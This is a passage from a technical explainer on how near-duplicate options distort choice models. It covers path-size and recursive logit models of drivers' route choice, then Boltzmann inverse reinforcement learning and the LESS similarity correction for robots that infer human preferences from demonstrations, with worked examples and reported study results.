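| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.429 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.476 | 0.487 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If the shared part is *s*, the path-size logit gives the coast road 1/(3 − *s*). Elimination by aspects gave the car the same probability against two buses that shared a part *s* of their weight. The path-size logit gets there with one extra term in a standard formula, which makes it much easier to fit to thousands of trips. (Bobu and colleagues apply a similar discount to robot trajectories.)

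Analysts have to recalculate path sizes whenever the available routes change. If street B closes, valley route A no longer shares its road with another route, so its path size should rise from 0.55 to 1 and commuters should divide evenly between it and the coast road. An analyst who keeps the old path sizes will forecast that 65% take the coast road.

### When the menu is only a sample

A route's path size depends on which other routes the model includes, and a city has too many routes to list them all. Analysts therefore use a computer to generate a short list for each trip and add the route the traveller took.

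This can badly distort the estimates. Suppose the computer almost never generates a certain back-street route. The route then appears on a list almost only when a traveller has taken it, so people seem to choose it nearly every time it is available. A model fitted to these lists will greatly overestimate how much people like back streets.

The remedy is the correction McFadden used for short lists of houses. Frejinger and Bierlaire generate routes by a random walk that favours links near the shortest path, so they can calculate the probability *q* that one walk produces a given route. They add ln(*k*/*q*) to the route's score, where *k* is the number of times the route was drawn, plus one if the traveller took it. If ten walks produce a main road twice and its *q* is 0.2, *k*/*q* is 10. For a back street with a *q* of 0.001 that is listed only because someone took it, *k*/*q* is 1,000. The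 correction raises the back street's score by 4.6 relative to the main road's, which explains its apparent popularity without assuming that anyone likes it more.

Frejinger and Bierlaire tested the method by simulating 3,000 trips on their network of 170 routes, using a path-size logit in which drivers slightly disliked speed bumps. They then tried to recover the model's coefficients from lists that averaged just under ten routes.

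| Routes used to calculate path size | Sampling correction | Path-size coefficient (true value 1) | Speed-bump coefficient (true value −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed routes | No | 1.94 | −1.91 |
| Listed routes | Yes | 0.41 | −0.23 |
| All 170 routes | No | −1.02 | −2.82 |
| All 170 routes | Yes | 1.04 | −0.09 |

The sampling correction alone is not enough, because a route that overlaps with fifty others may share little with the nine in the sample. Analysts cannot calculate path sizes from all the routes in a real city, so Frejinger, Bierlaire and Ben-Akiva (2009), in *Sampling of alternatives for route choice modeling*, propose an "expanded" path size that uses the sampling probabilities to approximate the full path size. They report that it outperforms the original path size on simulated data.

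These corrections help researchers estimate what drivers value, but forecasting is harder. In *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) describe correcting a forecast made from a sampled set of paths as an open problem.

### Choosing one link at a time

The recursive logit avoids listing routes. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) introduced it in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*. At each junction, the traveller chooses the next link by the Luce formula, taking into account both the link itself and how good the rest of the journey is likely to be. The value of the rest of the journey from junction *k* is an inclusive value, as in nested logit:

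*I*(*k*) = ln Σ exp(*R*(*a*) + *I*(*a*)),

where the sum runs over the links *a* that leave the junction, *R*(*a*) is the link's reward (usually negative, since travel takes time), and *I*(*a*) is the inclusive value at the far end of the link. At the destination, *I* is 0. The equations become linear if one solves for exp(*I*) instead of *I*, so a computer can solve them for a whole network without writing down a single route.

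A traveller who first decides between car and bus avoids the duplicates problem, but one who chooses roads in stages under the recursive logit does not, because the model does not treat the stages separately. The two equally good streets at the end of the valley road add ln 2 to that road's inclusive value. The valley road therefore has twice the weight of the coast road at the first junction, and each of the three routes again has a probability of 1/3.

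The recursive logit gives the same probabilities as a Luce model over every possible route, including routes with loops. In Zimmermann and Frejinger's toy network, about 3% of travellers make at least one loop. They also point out that the recursive logit is equivalent to a model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 for inferring preferences from behaviour and applied to taxi drivers' routes.

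The main advantage of the recursive logit is that its estimates don't depend on a list of routes. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated drivers in a network with 15 routes, using a coefficient of −2 for travel time. A Luce model with a list of only five routes, plus any other route that a driver took, produced an estimate of +3.35, which would mean that drivers preferred longer travel times (the fitting procedure also failed to converge). The recursive logit produced an estimate of −2.15 (standard error 0.15). It still worked when the simulated drivers ignored the three worst routes, even though the model included all 15 as options.

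Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, deal with overlap by letting the amount of randomness vary from junction to junction. Each link *k* has a scale μ(*k*), which sets how random the choice at its far end is. In the example, if the valley road has a scale of μ and the choice at the first junction has a scale of 1, the two streets add only μ ln 2 to the inclusive value. The coast road's probability is then 1/(1 + 2^μ), as in a nested logit with λ = μ.

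The odds between two routes can now depend on the rest of the network. In one example, three routes start with one link and three with another. Removing the most popular route raises the shares of the two other routes that start with the same link by 151%, and the shares of the remaining three by 93%. The recursive logit would raise all five shares by the same percentage.

In the nested version, however, the discount depends on where the routes overlap. Suppose the valley routes start on different streets and then merge, still sharing 90% of their length. The commuter now chooses among three streets at the start, two of which lead to the same road. Each route gets a probability of 1/3 whatever the scales are, whereas the path-size logit still gives the coast road 0.476.

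The nested version also takes much longer to estimate. Zimmermann and Frejinger cite a study of cyclists on a network of 42,384 links, in which the recursive logit took one hour to estimate and the nested version took 336 hours.

### Car trips in Borlänge

Mai and colleagues compared the recursive and nested recursive logits, each with and without "link size", on 1,832 car trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge, whose road network has 7,459 links. Link size is a measure of overlap that Fosgerau and colleagues had designed to work link by link, and it is larger for links that carry more of the expected traffic. The network has too many links to estimate a separate scale for each, so Mai and colleagues made each link's scale depend on its travel time, its link size and the number of links leaving its far end.

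They also tested the forecasts by repeatedly fitting the models to 80% of the trips and predicting the other 20%. The last column of the table shows the geometric mean probability that each model gave to the route a driver took, calculated from the average error over 40 such tests.

| Model | Log-likelihood on all trips | Average error on held-out trips | Average probability of the route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
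| Recursive logit | −6,303.9 | 3.392 | 3.4% |
| Nested recursive logit | −6,187.9 | 3.336 | 3.6% |
| Recursive logit with link size | −6,045.6 | 3.252 | 3.9% |
| Nested recursive logit with link size | −5,952.0 | 3.204 | 4.1% |

Adding a simple link-size term or a nested structure to correct for overlap improves the forecasts, and using both works best. The link-size term helps more, even though it takes much less computation to fit. The gains are modest, but the probabilities are for an exact route, so a driver who turned one street early would count as having taken a different route.

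In both models that included link size, drivers tended to avoid links with a high link size, as the theory of overlap predicts. But Frejinger and Bierlaire had found the opposite in their 2006 paper, which also used GPS records from Borlänge. They fitted a path-size logit to 2,978 observations and estimated a κ of −0.28, when it should be positive. With that value, the coast road would get 30%, less than the third that the Luce model gives it.

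Frejinger and Bierlaire suggest that drivers may like overlapping routes because they can switch from one to another on the way. They also suspect that the result may come from the menus of routes used in the model. Their program removed one link at a time from the shortest path and looked for the best route without it, which tends to produce many small variations on one route. Only 5% of the routes on the resulting menus had no overlap with another. For a fifth of the journeys, the program did not generate any of the routes that drivers had taken. The recursive models needed no such menus, which may be why they gave the expected sign, but the difference could also arise because the two studies used different selections of trips and different road attributes.

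The recursive logit has not replaced the path-size logit everywhere, partly because, as *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) points out, it requires inverting very large matrices for large networks. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) still applies the path-size logit to electric bicycles, and sets κ to 1 instead of estimating it. Fixing κ guarantees that overlap counts against a route, so the study cannot test whether cyclists discount overlapping routes.

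### Shared length and perceived similarity

Frejinger and Bierlaire propose that people think of routes in terms of well-known roads, such as Fifth Avenue in New York, so drivers may not judge similarity by the length of road that two routes share. Two routes that use different stretches of the same main road may seem alike even though they never overlap. To test this in Borlänge, they added a random term shared by routes that used the same section of a national road. This added only one parameter and improved the log-likelihood from −4,174.7 to −4,142.4. They also cite work by Sascha Hoogendoorn-Lanser and colleagues on trips that combine several kinds of transport, in which path size fitted best when it measured overlap by the number of shared legs, such as a train ride, rather than by time or distance.

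The path-size term also has only a loose basis in the theory of choice. Frejinger and Bierlaire derive it by treating each link as a group of routes. A group of *N* similar options gets a bonus of ln *N*, as a census tract does for its dwellings, so they subtract ln *N* from each member. The derivation ignores the additional correlation between routes that share several links. The path-size term also leaves the odds between the two valley routes unchanged, however short their separate streets are, whereas nested logit makes small differences between similar options matter more.

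*Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) shows that C-logit and the path-size logit both fit into the generalized-extreme-value family if each route has a size weight. They are therefore random utility models for any fixed set of routes. But the size weights change when the set changes, which can produce forecasts that no random utility model allows.

Suppose valley route B is as long as the others but so congested that nobody takes it. Adding it to the choice set still lowers A's path size to 0.55, so the coast road's forecast share rises from 50% to 65%. This increase violates regularity. It also goes to the route that B does not resemble, which is the reverse of the attraction effect.

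Real networks contain many long routes that no sensible driver would take, and Duncan (2021) describes how these distort the path sizes of realistic routes. One remedy, by Michael Ramming, gives longer routes less weight when counting how many share a link, and an exponent controls how quickly the weight falls with length. Hoogendoorn-Lanser and colleagues got their best fit with an exponent of 14. But Frejinger and Bierlaire show that a very large exponent can remove the whole penalty from the shortest of several overlapping routes while heavily penalising one that is only 1% longer. They recommend using the original formula with a model that represents the remaining correlation directly.

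## How do near-duplicate trajectories distort the preferences a robot infers?

Robots can learn what people want much as transport researchers learn what drivers value. A person demonstrates a task, perhaps by guiding a robot arm as it carries a cup across a table, and the robot searches for a reward that makes the demonstrated movements probable. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it leads to the same logit probabilities as econometric models of decisions over time. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences.

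### One weight for every trajectory

The robot describes each trajectory τ by a list of features *f*(τ), such as its length and how close it comes to an obstacle. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, *R*(τ) = θ·*f*(τ), and the robot has to learn the weights θ. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives each trajectory the probability

P(τ) = exp(*R*(τ)) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ exp(*R*(τ′)).

The sum *Z* includes a term for every trajectory the person could have chosen, so each near-duplicate affects the result by adding its own term.

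Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived this formula without Luce's axiom in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a model whose trajectories have the same features, on average, as the demonstrations. If drivers average three miles of motorway and two left turns per trip, the model's trips should too. Many probability distributions meet this requirement, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), which spreads probability as evenly as the requirement allows. In that distribution, ln P(τ) equals θ·*f*(τ) plus a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. The argument for this choice is that any other distribution would favour some paths for reasons other than their features.

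With no demonstrations to match, the robot assigns every path equal probability, so its prediction about whether a person will pass an obstacle on the left or the right depends only on how many paths there are on each side.

Ziebart and colleagues consider it an advantage that their model gives equally good paths equal probabilities. In their example, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and paths 1 and 2 begin with the same turn. Their model gives each path a probability of a third. An older model, which applies the Boltzmann formula to each turn separately, gives path 3 a half and the others a quarter each. They object that these probabilities are unequal and that they change on the return trip from B to A. But a half, a quarter and a quarter are the intuitive probabilities for a choice between a car and two buses. If paths 1 and 2 are nearly the same, the older model gives the better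 answer here. The objection about the return trip still holds, because two paths are equally alike in both directions.

They compared the two models on 7,403 Pittsburgh taxi trips not used to fit them. On average, the most probable route under their model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% under the older one. This result slightly favours counting paths separately. However, a model can predict trips well on the road network where it learned even if its rewards partly reflect the path counts.

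### A preference that nobody has

Consider a person who walks past a table many times a day and does not care which side they pass on. They go left half the time. The robot's menu contains one left path and three nearly identical right paths, all of the same length. The only feature is whether a path goes left, so the robot has one number to learn, the reward θ for going left. The Boltzmann model predicts

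P(left) = exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 3).

This equals 1/2 only if exp(θ) = 3, so the robot infers that going left is worth ln 3, or about 1.10, more than going right. The Luce model gives *n* copies a combined bonus of ln *n*, and the fit cancels it by raising the lone path's reward.

If someone then moves a chair so that only one path remains on each side, the robot predicts that the person will go left 75% of the time, but they still go left half the time. The mistake can do more harm when the robot uses the inferred reward to choose its own actions. A robot that has learned that each extra metre lowers the reward by 0.5 units will carry the person's shopping up to 2.2 metres further to pass on the left, although the person does not mind which way it goes.

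Simulations can easily miss this error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the exponential, or Boltzmann, model of trajectories. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) trains robots with this model and generates some of its reference data from simulated people who follow it. If such simulated people were indifferent between left and right, they would go right three times in four, and a robot that assumed the same model would correctly infer that they had no preference.

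### How uneven the crowding can be

Ratios can be much larger than three to one. A street grid four blocks by four has 70 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite corner. Each route crosses the grid's other diagonal after four blocks, at one of five junctions.

| Junction where the route crosses the diagonal | Shortest routes through it |
|---|---|
| Outer corner | 1 |
| Between that corner and the centre | 16 |
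| Centre | 36 |
| Between the centre and the other corner | 16 |
| Other outer corner | 1 |

More than half of the routes, 36 in all, pass through the centre, while only one goes round each outer corner. If a person uses the centre and one of the corners equally often, a robot with a separate reward for each junction will infer that the corner is better by ln 36, or about 3.6. On the ten-by-ten grid of the previous section, 63,504 of the 184,756 shortest routes pass through the centre and still only one goes round each corner, so the spurious preference grows to about 11.

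Some of these 36 central routes have no streets in common, so they are not all near-copies of one another. They count as duplicates only for someone who cares about nothing but where they cross, perhaps because there is a noisy market in the central square. Someone who chooses street by street may really pass through the centre more often because more routes lead there.

The same counting affects programs that build things step by step. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) discusses a program that assembles molecules piece by piece and samples its sequences of steps by maximum entropy. The program produces a molecule that it can assemble in two orders twice as often as an equally good one that it can assemble in only one. Someone who wants good molecules has no reason to prefer those that can be assembled in more ways.

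### Learning too much and too little

Bobu and colleagues describe the distortion as an error in how much the robot learns from a demonstration. In a crowded region, many other trajectories have similar features and so score about as well as the demonstration. Their terms in *Z* lower its probability, and the robot learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from a demonstration in a sparse region, where there are few such alternatives.

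Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with simulated demonstrations of getting past two obstacles. Two of the demonstrations passed fairly close to the lower obstacle, in a region relatively crowded with similar trajectories. The others kept away from both obstacles, in a region with very few similar trajectories. The Boltzmann learner nearly ignored the first two and confidently concluded that it should avoid both obstacles. That was correct, but they point out that it was luck. If the two demonstrations near the obstacle had been in the sparse region instead, the learner would have been confident of the wrong answer.

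The table example shows both errors. Suppose the robot compares the hypothesis that the person prefers left by ln 3 with the hypothesis that they are indifferent. The table below gives the factor by which each demonstration multiplies the odds of a preference for left.

| Demonstration | Right paths counted as one option | Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.5 | 2 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| One of each | 0.75 | 1.33 |

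Under the Boltzmann model, the robot gives too much weight to a left trip as evidence of a preference for left, and too little to a right trip as evidence against it. After one trip each way, the robot should have moved towards inferring indifference, but it has moved towards inferring a preference for left.

### Why a surprising demonstration need not teach more

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the claim about sparse regions plausible but not obvious, and checked it in a simplified setting. He sorted the trajectories into clusters whose members have identical features, and therefore identical rewards. If cluster *c* contains *n*(*c*) trajectories, each with reward *R*(*c*), the Boltzmann model is equivalent to choosing a cluster with probability proportional to *n*(*c*) exp(*R*(*c*)) and then picking a trajectory from it at random. A model that treats each cluster as one option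 leaves out the factor *n*(*c*) but is otherwise the same. Shah took this second model as correct and asked whether a robot using the Boltzmann model learns more from a demonstration in a small cluster than a robot using the second model.

A demonstration in a small cluster is surprising because the Boltzmann model gives such clusters a low probability, but it need not change the robot's beliefs much. Only the ratio of the demonstration's probabilities under the two hypotheses matters, and both can be very low without the demonstration favouring either hypothesis.

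Suppose hypothesis 1 says that the rewards are *R*₁ and hypothesis 2 says that they are *R*₂. After a demonstration in cluster *c*, the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 are

prior odds × exp(*R*₁(*c*) − *R*₂(*c*)) × [Σ *n*(*k*) exp(*R*₂(*k*)) / Σ *n*(*k*) exp(*R*₁(*k*))],

where both sums run over all the clusters *k*. The size of the demonstrated cluster appears in the probability of the demonstration under both hypotheses, so it cancels, and it survives only inside the two sums. Setting every *n*(*k*) to 1 gives the odds for the model that treats each cluster as one option. The two models therefore differ only in the ratio in square brackets, which compares how attractive the whole menu is under the two hypotheses. In the Boltzmann model, large clusters count for more in that comparison.

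The claim usually still holds after this correction. Suppose the demonstration supports hypothesis 1 because that hypothesis gives the demonstrated cluster a high reward. If the cluster is small, its high reward adds little to the Boltzmann sum for hypothesis 1, which is in the denominator of the ratio. The ratio is therefore larger than if each cluster counted once, and the robot's belief shifts further towards hypothesis 1. With only two clusters, this always happens if the demonstrated one is smaller.

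With three or more clusters, the distortion depends on how the hypotheses rate the clusters the person did not choose. For example, a person might be able to cross a building through a narrow gap by the window, over an open floor or along a corridor. The robot has to infer whether they like light or quiet.

| Way across | Number of paths | Weight if they like light | Weight if they like quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
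| Gap by the window | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Open floor | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Corridor | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The person takes the gap. If each way across counts as one option, the probability of this is 2/6 for someone who likes light and 1/6 for someone who likes quiet, so the odds in favour of light double. In the Boltzmann model, the probabilities are 2/63 and 1/25, so the odds in favour of light fall by about a fifth. Although the gap is in a sparse region, the robot's error is to update in the wrong direction rather than to learn too much from the demonstration. This happens because, under the Boltzmann model, a person who likes light crosses the open floor 95% of the time, against 80% for a person who likes quiet, so the robot treats avoiding it as evidence for quiet.

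The size of the demonstrated cluster therefore does not reliably indicate the error in a particular inference. Finding that error requires computing the likelihood ratio over the whole menu.

### Continuous movements have no natural count

A robot arm can move along infinitely many trajectories, so *Z* becomes an integral instead of a sum. An integral needs a measure of how much each region of trajectory space counts, and that measure depends on the numbers used to describe a trajectory.

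Suppose a person moves a cup one metre at a constant speed of between 0.2 and 1 metre per second, which takes between one and five seconds. If all these movements have the same reward, the Boltzmann model spreads probability evenly over them. It predicts that half the movements will be faster than 0.6 metres per second if the probability is spread evenly over speeds, but only a sixth if it is spread evenly over durations. The predictions differ even though the movements and their rewards are the same.

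The choice of description therefore affects the inferred preference. If the person's speeds are spread evenly, a robot that integrates over speeds will infer that they are indifferent to speed. A robot that integrates over durations will see more short movements than it would expect from an indifferent person. With a flexible enough reward, it will infer a penalty of 2 ln *t* for a movement that takes *t* seconds, which is the continuous version of the ln 3 error. This penalty makes a five-second movement worse than a one-second movement by about 3.2.

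Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the model in a form that makes the assumption visible. They start with a reference distribution *q* over trajectories and choose the distribution closest to *q* that matches the demonstrated features. The result is

P(τ) = *q*(τ) exp(*R*(τ)) / *Z*,

with *q*(τ) included in each term of *Z* as well. The original model takes *q* from the randomness of the environment alone, so when actions have certain outcomes, every path counts equally. A related method, relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, takes *q* partly from a baseline way of behaving. In the table example, setting *q* to 1/2 for the left path and 1/6 for each right path leads the robot to infer, correctly, that the person has no preference.

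If the reward is flexible enough, a researcher cannot tell which *q* is right from demonstrations on a single menu. Only the sum ln *q*(τ) + *R*(τ) affects the probabilities, so a path that people take often may have a high reward or a high *q*. A researcher can begin to separate the two by changing the menu, for example by closing two of the right-hand paths and checking whether the person's habits change.

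### The trajectories the robot happens to consider

The integral can rarely be solved for a real arm, so researchers approximate it, which adds another source of variation. *Diversity in Action* (2020) lists several methods. Some researchers use only the trajectories they have observed, while others draw a random sample. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) uses a third method, which approximates the reward near each demonstration and integrates over that neighbourhood. This method compares a movement to the right of the table only with slight variations of it, so the number of distinct paths on the left has no effect. The robot also learns nothing about why the person did not go left.

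When trajectories are sampled at random, the inferred preference can depend on the sample. Suppose a computer draws ten trajectories around the table from a space where a quarter of them go left. One sample may contain one left path and nine right paths, and another may contain four and six. If the demonstrations go left half the time, the robot infers a preference for left of 2.2 from the first sample and 0.4 from the second.

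*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a correction like the one for sampled routes. It makes the estimate of *Z* right on average if the sampler can produce every trajectory. But it moves the robot's inference towards the Boltzmann model's result, which still gives the right-hand side three times as much weight as the left.

A larger sample will not help if it includes movements that the person could not have made. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes an inexperienced user who wants a robot arm to keep a cup of coffee upright but cannot avoid spilling three quarters of it. If the reward changes by one unit for each quarter of the coffee spilled, and the robot's menu includes spills of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, the demonstration makes it 7.4 times as likely that the user wants to spill the coffee as to keep it upright. If the menu includes only the two spills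 the user could produce, 75 and 100%, the demonstration favours upright by a factor of 2.7. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that, in the most extreme case, a wrong menu can shift the robot's inference strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a perfectly rational user, a menu that is too large can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while with one that is too small, at worst the robot learns nothing. They therefore recommend erring towards a small menu made up of the demonstrations and similar or simpler movements. This keeps the robot from overestimating the user's skill, but it also fills the menu with near-copies of what the user did.

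## Does reweighting trajectories by similarity fix the problem?

A robot could avoid counting near-copies separately by giving a trajectory less weight the more neighbours it has. Bobu and colleagues' LESS model ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections") does this by keeping the Boltzmann formula but dividing each trajectory's weight by the density of similar trajectories around it. With one path on the left of the table and three nearly identical paths on the right, LESS gives the left path a probability of 1/2 and each right path 1/6. A robot that watches someone go left half the time then correctly infers that they have no preference.

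### From shared attributes to crowding

Bobu and colleagues start from the attribute rule, in which a person first picks an attribute and then an option that has it. They treat a trajectory's complete list of feature values as its one attribute, so two trajectories share an attribute only if all their features are equal. The attribute's weight is the exponentiated reward, and every trajectory that has it has it with an intensity of 1. The rule then becomes

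P(τ) = [exp(*R*(τ)) / Σ exp(*R*(φ))] × 1/*n*(τ),

where the sum runs over the distinct lists of feature values φ on the menu, and *n*(τ) is the number of trajectories with the same features as τ, including τ itself. If no two trajectories have the same features, this is the Boltzmann model. If some do, they share the probability of a single option.

Two movements of a real arm almost never have exactly the same features. Under this rule, a path that passes a millimetre further from the table would count as completely new, just as a bus in a slightly different red does in the Luce model. LESS therefore replaces the count *n*(τ) with a soft count,

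*D*(τ) = Σ exp(−*d*(τ, τ′)² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ on the menu, including τ, and *d*(τ, τ′) is the distance between the two in feature space. The bandwidth σ sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. An exact copy adds 1 to the count, a trajectory at a distance of σ adds 0.61, and one at three times that distance adds 0.01. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(*R*(τ))/*D*(τ). For a continuous range of movements the sum becomes an integral, and *D* measures the density of trajectories in that part of feature space.

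In the notation of Snoswell and colleagues, LESS sets the reference distribution *q*(τ) in proportion to 1/*D*(τ). The demonstrated path's own *D* cancels when the robot compares two hypotheses about the reward, as the cluster sizes do in Rohin Shah's analysis. The correction therefore affects what the robot learns only through *Z*.

The path-size logit also discounts routes that are similar to others, but it measures similarity by how much road they share. LESS compares only features, so two paths on opposite sides of a room are near-copies if they have the same length and the same clearance from the furniture. Trajectories with the same features have the same reward, so LESS never makes an option share its probability with an exact copy that is worse. The path-size logit lacks this protection, so adding a congested valley route that nobody takes can raise the coast road's share. LESS can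 still have this problem with near-copies if the bandwidth σ is wide. Suppose there are two equally good paths, one on each side of a table, and a second path on the right has a reward 3 units lower. If σ is wide enough to treat the two right paths as the same, adding the worse one raises the left path's share from 50% to 66%.

LESS also changes the predictions for the cup that a person moves at between 0.2 and 1 metre per second. The Boltzmann model's predictions depended on whether the robot described the movements by speed or by duration. Under LESS with a narrow bandwidth, that description no longer matters, because dividing by the density cancels its effect. But the predictions still depend on an arbitrary choice of which feature the robot uses to compare trajectories. If the feature is speed, LESS predicts that an indifferent person moves faster than 0.6 metres per second half the time,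 and if it is duration, a sixth of the time.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth must be wider than the gaps between near-copies and narrower than the gaps between real alternatives. Suppose the feature is where a path passes the table, and the three right paths pass 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres from the left one. All four paths have the same reward.

| Bandwidth σ (metres) | Probability of going left |
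|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 10 | 25% |

LESS gives the same answer as the Boltzmann model at both ends of the table. When σ is very small, each trajectory's only neighbour is itself, so *D* is 1 for all four. When σ is very large, each trajectory has all four as neighbours, including itself, so *D* is 4 for all of them. *D* cancels in both cases, and the same happens on any finite menu of trajectories with distinct features.

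Bobu and colleagues choose σ automatically. They estimate the density at each trajectory in a sample and pick the σ that maximises the sum of the logarithms of these densities. As printed, the rule doesn't work, because each trajectory counts as its own neighbour. The density includes a factor of 1/(σ√(2π)), so a trajectory's contribution to its own density grows without limit as σ shrinks. Once σ is much smaller than the gaps between trajectories, halving it doubles every density and adds ln 2 to the total for each trajectory. The sum therefore has no maximum. A program searching for one would return the smallest σ it was allowed to try, and LESS would then merge only exact copies.

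The usual remedy is to leave each point out when estimating the density at that point. The R Documentation page for *h.mlcv*, a statistical function that does this, credits the method to Habbema, Hermans and Van den Broeck in 1971 and to Duin in 1976. Bobu and colleagues may have done the same in their program, since their results differ clearly from the Boltzmann model's and would not if σ had been close to zero. The project page, *Robot Models of Human Behavior* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), lists a talk but no code that would show whether they did.

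Leaving each point out can make σ too wide when one trajectory is isolated. That trajectory's density is almost zero, and its logarithm a large negative number, unless σ is wide enough to reach its nearest neighbour. The rule therefore widens σ, which reduces the weight of the trajectory LESS is supposed to protect. For the four paths round the table, the corrected rule picks a σ of about 1.1 metres, which gives the left path 39%, compared with 49% at a σ of 0.5. One stray path matters less in a large sample, but the problem need not disappear. Broniatowski, Deheuvels and Devroye (1989), in *On the Relationship Between Stability of Extreme Order Statistics and Convergence*, prove that the resulting estimate approaches the true density only if the most extreme values stabilise as the sample grows, which they don't with heavy-tailed data.

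### Seventy-seven choices

Bobu and colleagues tested whether people choose as LESS predicts with 80 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In a web browser, participants chose a short path across a grid, from a start to a goal, that avoided an obstacle. Because participants might also have had other preferences, such as for one side, the researchers included a control version with one path on each side. In that version, 19 of 40 choices (47.5%) were for the left.

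The experimental version added two paths on the right, close to the existing one. If each new path is as attractive as the existing one, the Boltzmann model predicts that the left share will fall to 19/(19 + 3 × 21), or 23%. LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, or 15 out of 37.

That is much closer to the LESS prediction, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval around 15 out of 37 runs from 26% to 57%, which includes the LESS prediction and just excludes the Boltzmann prediction of 23%. However, the 23% is an estimate that depends on the 40 choices in the control. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction (*p* ≈ 0.08) and 0.6 from the LESS prediction. This favours LESS without ruling out the Boltzmann model. About 50 choices in each version would have given an 80% chance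 of detecting a difference as large as LESS predicts, at the 5% significance level.

We also can't tell from the study how far people merge near-copies. If the three right paths form a nest, the best estimate of the dissimilarity parameter λ is about 0.26, but the 95% interval runs from 0, where the paths count as one option, to 1, where they count as three. The same shares would also appear if some people habitually kept left and others kept right, even if nobody saw the three right paths as alike.

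The experiment didn't test the part of LESS that measures similarity. Bobu and colleagues assigned the crowding values themselves, 1 for the left path and 3 for each right path, instead of calculating them from features with a bandwidth. If they had used only path length and distance from the obstacle as features, a left path and its mirror image on the right would have had identical features. All four paths could then have been near-copies, and LESS would have made the same predictions as the Boltzmann model. Participants also picked from a few paths drawn on a screen, whereas someone guiding a robot arm has no such list. Bobu and colleagues call these choices simplistic and ask for studies in more realistic settings.

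### Simulated people

With real people, a researcher never knows the true reward and so can't check whether a robot has inferred it. Bobu and colleagues therefore also simulated people with known rewards. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations in which people chose trajectories according to LESS, and another 1,200 in which they chose according to the Boltzmann model. Two robots, one assuming each model, tried to infer the reward from every set. Each robot was scored by the probability it gave to the true reward.

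Bobu and colleagues report that each robot did better when its assumption matched the way the simulated people chose. The simulations can't show which model is wrong about real people, so the case for LESS still depends on the 77 choices in the browser study and on the older evidence for similarity effects.

Another simulation removed one feature from the robot's list. LESS still made better inferences than the Boltzmann model, although the missing feature might be expected to hurt LESS more, because LESS uses the features both to calculate the reward and to decide which trajectories are alike. Bobu and colleagues are cautious about this result, since they can't tell whether LESS tolerates a missing feature or kept an advantage it already had in the simulations.

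A poor list of features can defeat the correction. If the robot at the table records only path length, and all four paths are equally long, they count as copies of one another and each gets probability 1/4. If it also records floor brightness, which varies a good deal on the right-hand side, the three paths there spread out in feature space and count as three options, even if the person has never noticed the light.

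### Twelve people and a robot arm

In the last experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug to a goal. They had to keep the mug close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another, and away from their own bodies in the third. Bobu and colleagues didn't know each person's true reward, so they measured how consistent the robot's inferences were. For each demonstration, the robot approximated *Z* with a random sample of trajectories and calculated how probable each reward was. It did this with ten different samples, and the researchers measured how much the ten results varied. They repeated this with samples of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories.

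| Demonstrations | Which model gave more consistent answers |
|---|---|
| One person, laptop task, 10 to 100 sampled trajectories | LESS |
| One person, laptop task, 300 or 1,000 sampled trajectories | No significant difference |
| All 12 people together | Boltzmann |

The table task showed the same trend as the laptop task. The task of keeping the mug away from the body did not, and the two models differed significantly on it only with 1,000 trajectories. Bobu and colleagues think the demonstrations for that task were more ambiguous.

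It makes sense that LESS is steadier with small samples, because it corrects for accidents of sampling in the same way as for real crowding. In the earlier example of two random samples of paths round the table, the robot using the Boltzmann model inferred a preference for left of 2.2 from one sample and 0.4 from the other. With LESS, it would infer no preference from either sample if the left paths were all like one another and so were the right paths.

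A bigger sample also removes these accidents, so an engineer with enough computing power may not need LESS for this purpose. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a related study with the same kind of arm, used a sample of 1,500 trajectories, which is well into the range where the laptop task showed no difference. But a large sample doesn't remove the bias towards crowded regions. It only makes the Boltzmann robot reach the same biased answer every time. A test of consistency can't detect this bias, because even a robot that ignored its demonstrations would be perfectly consistent.

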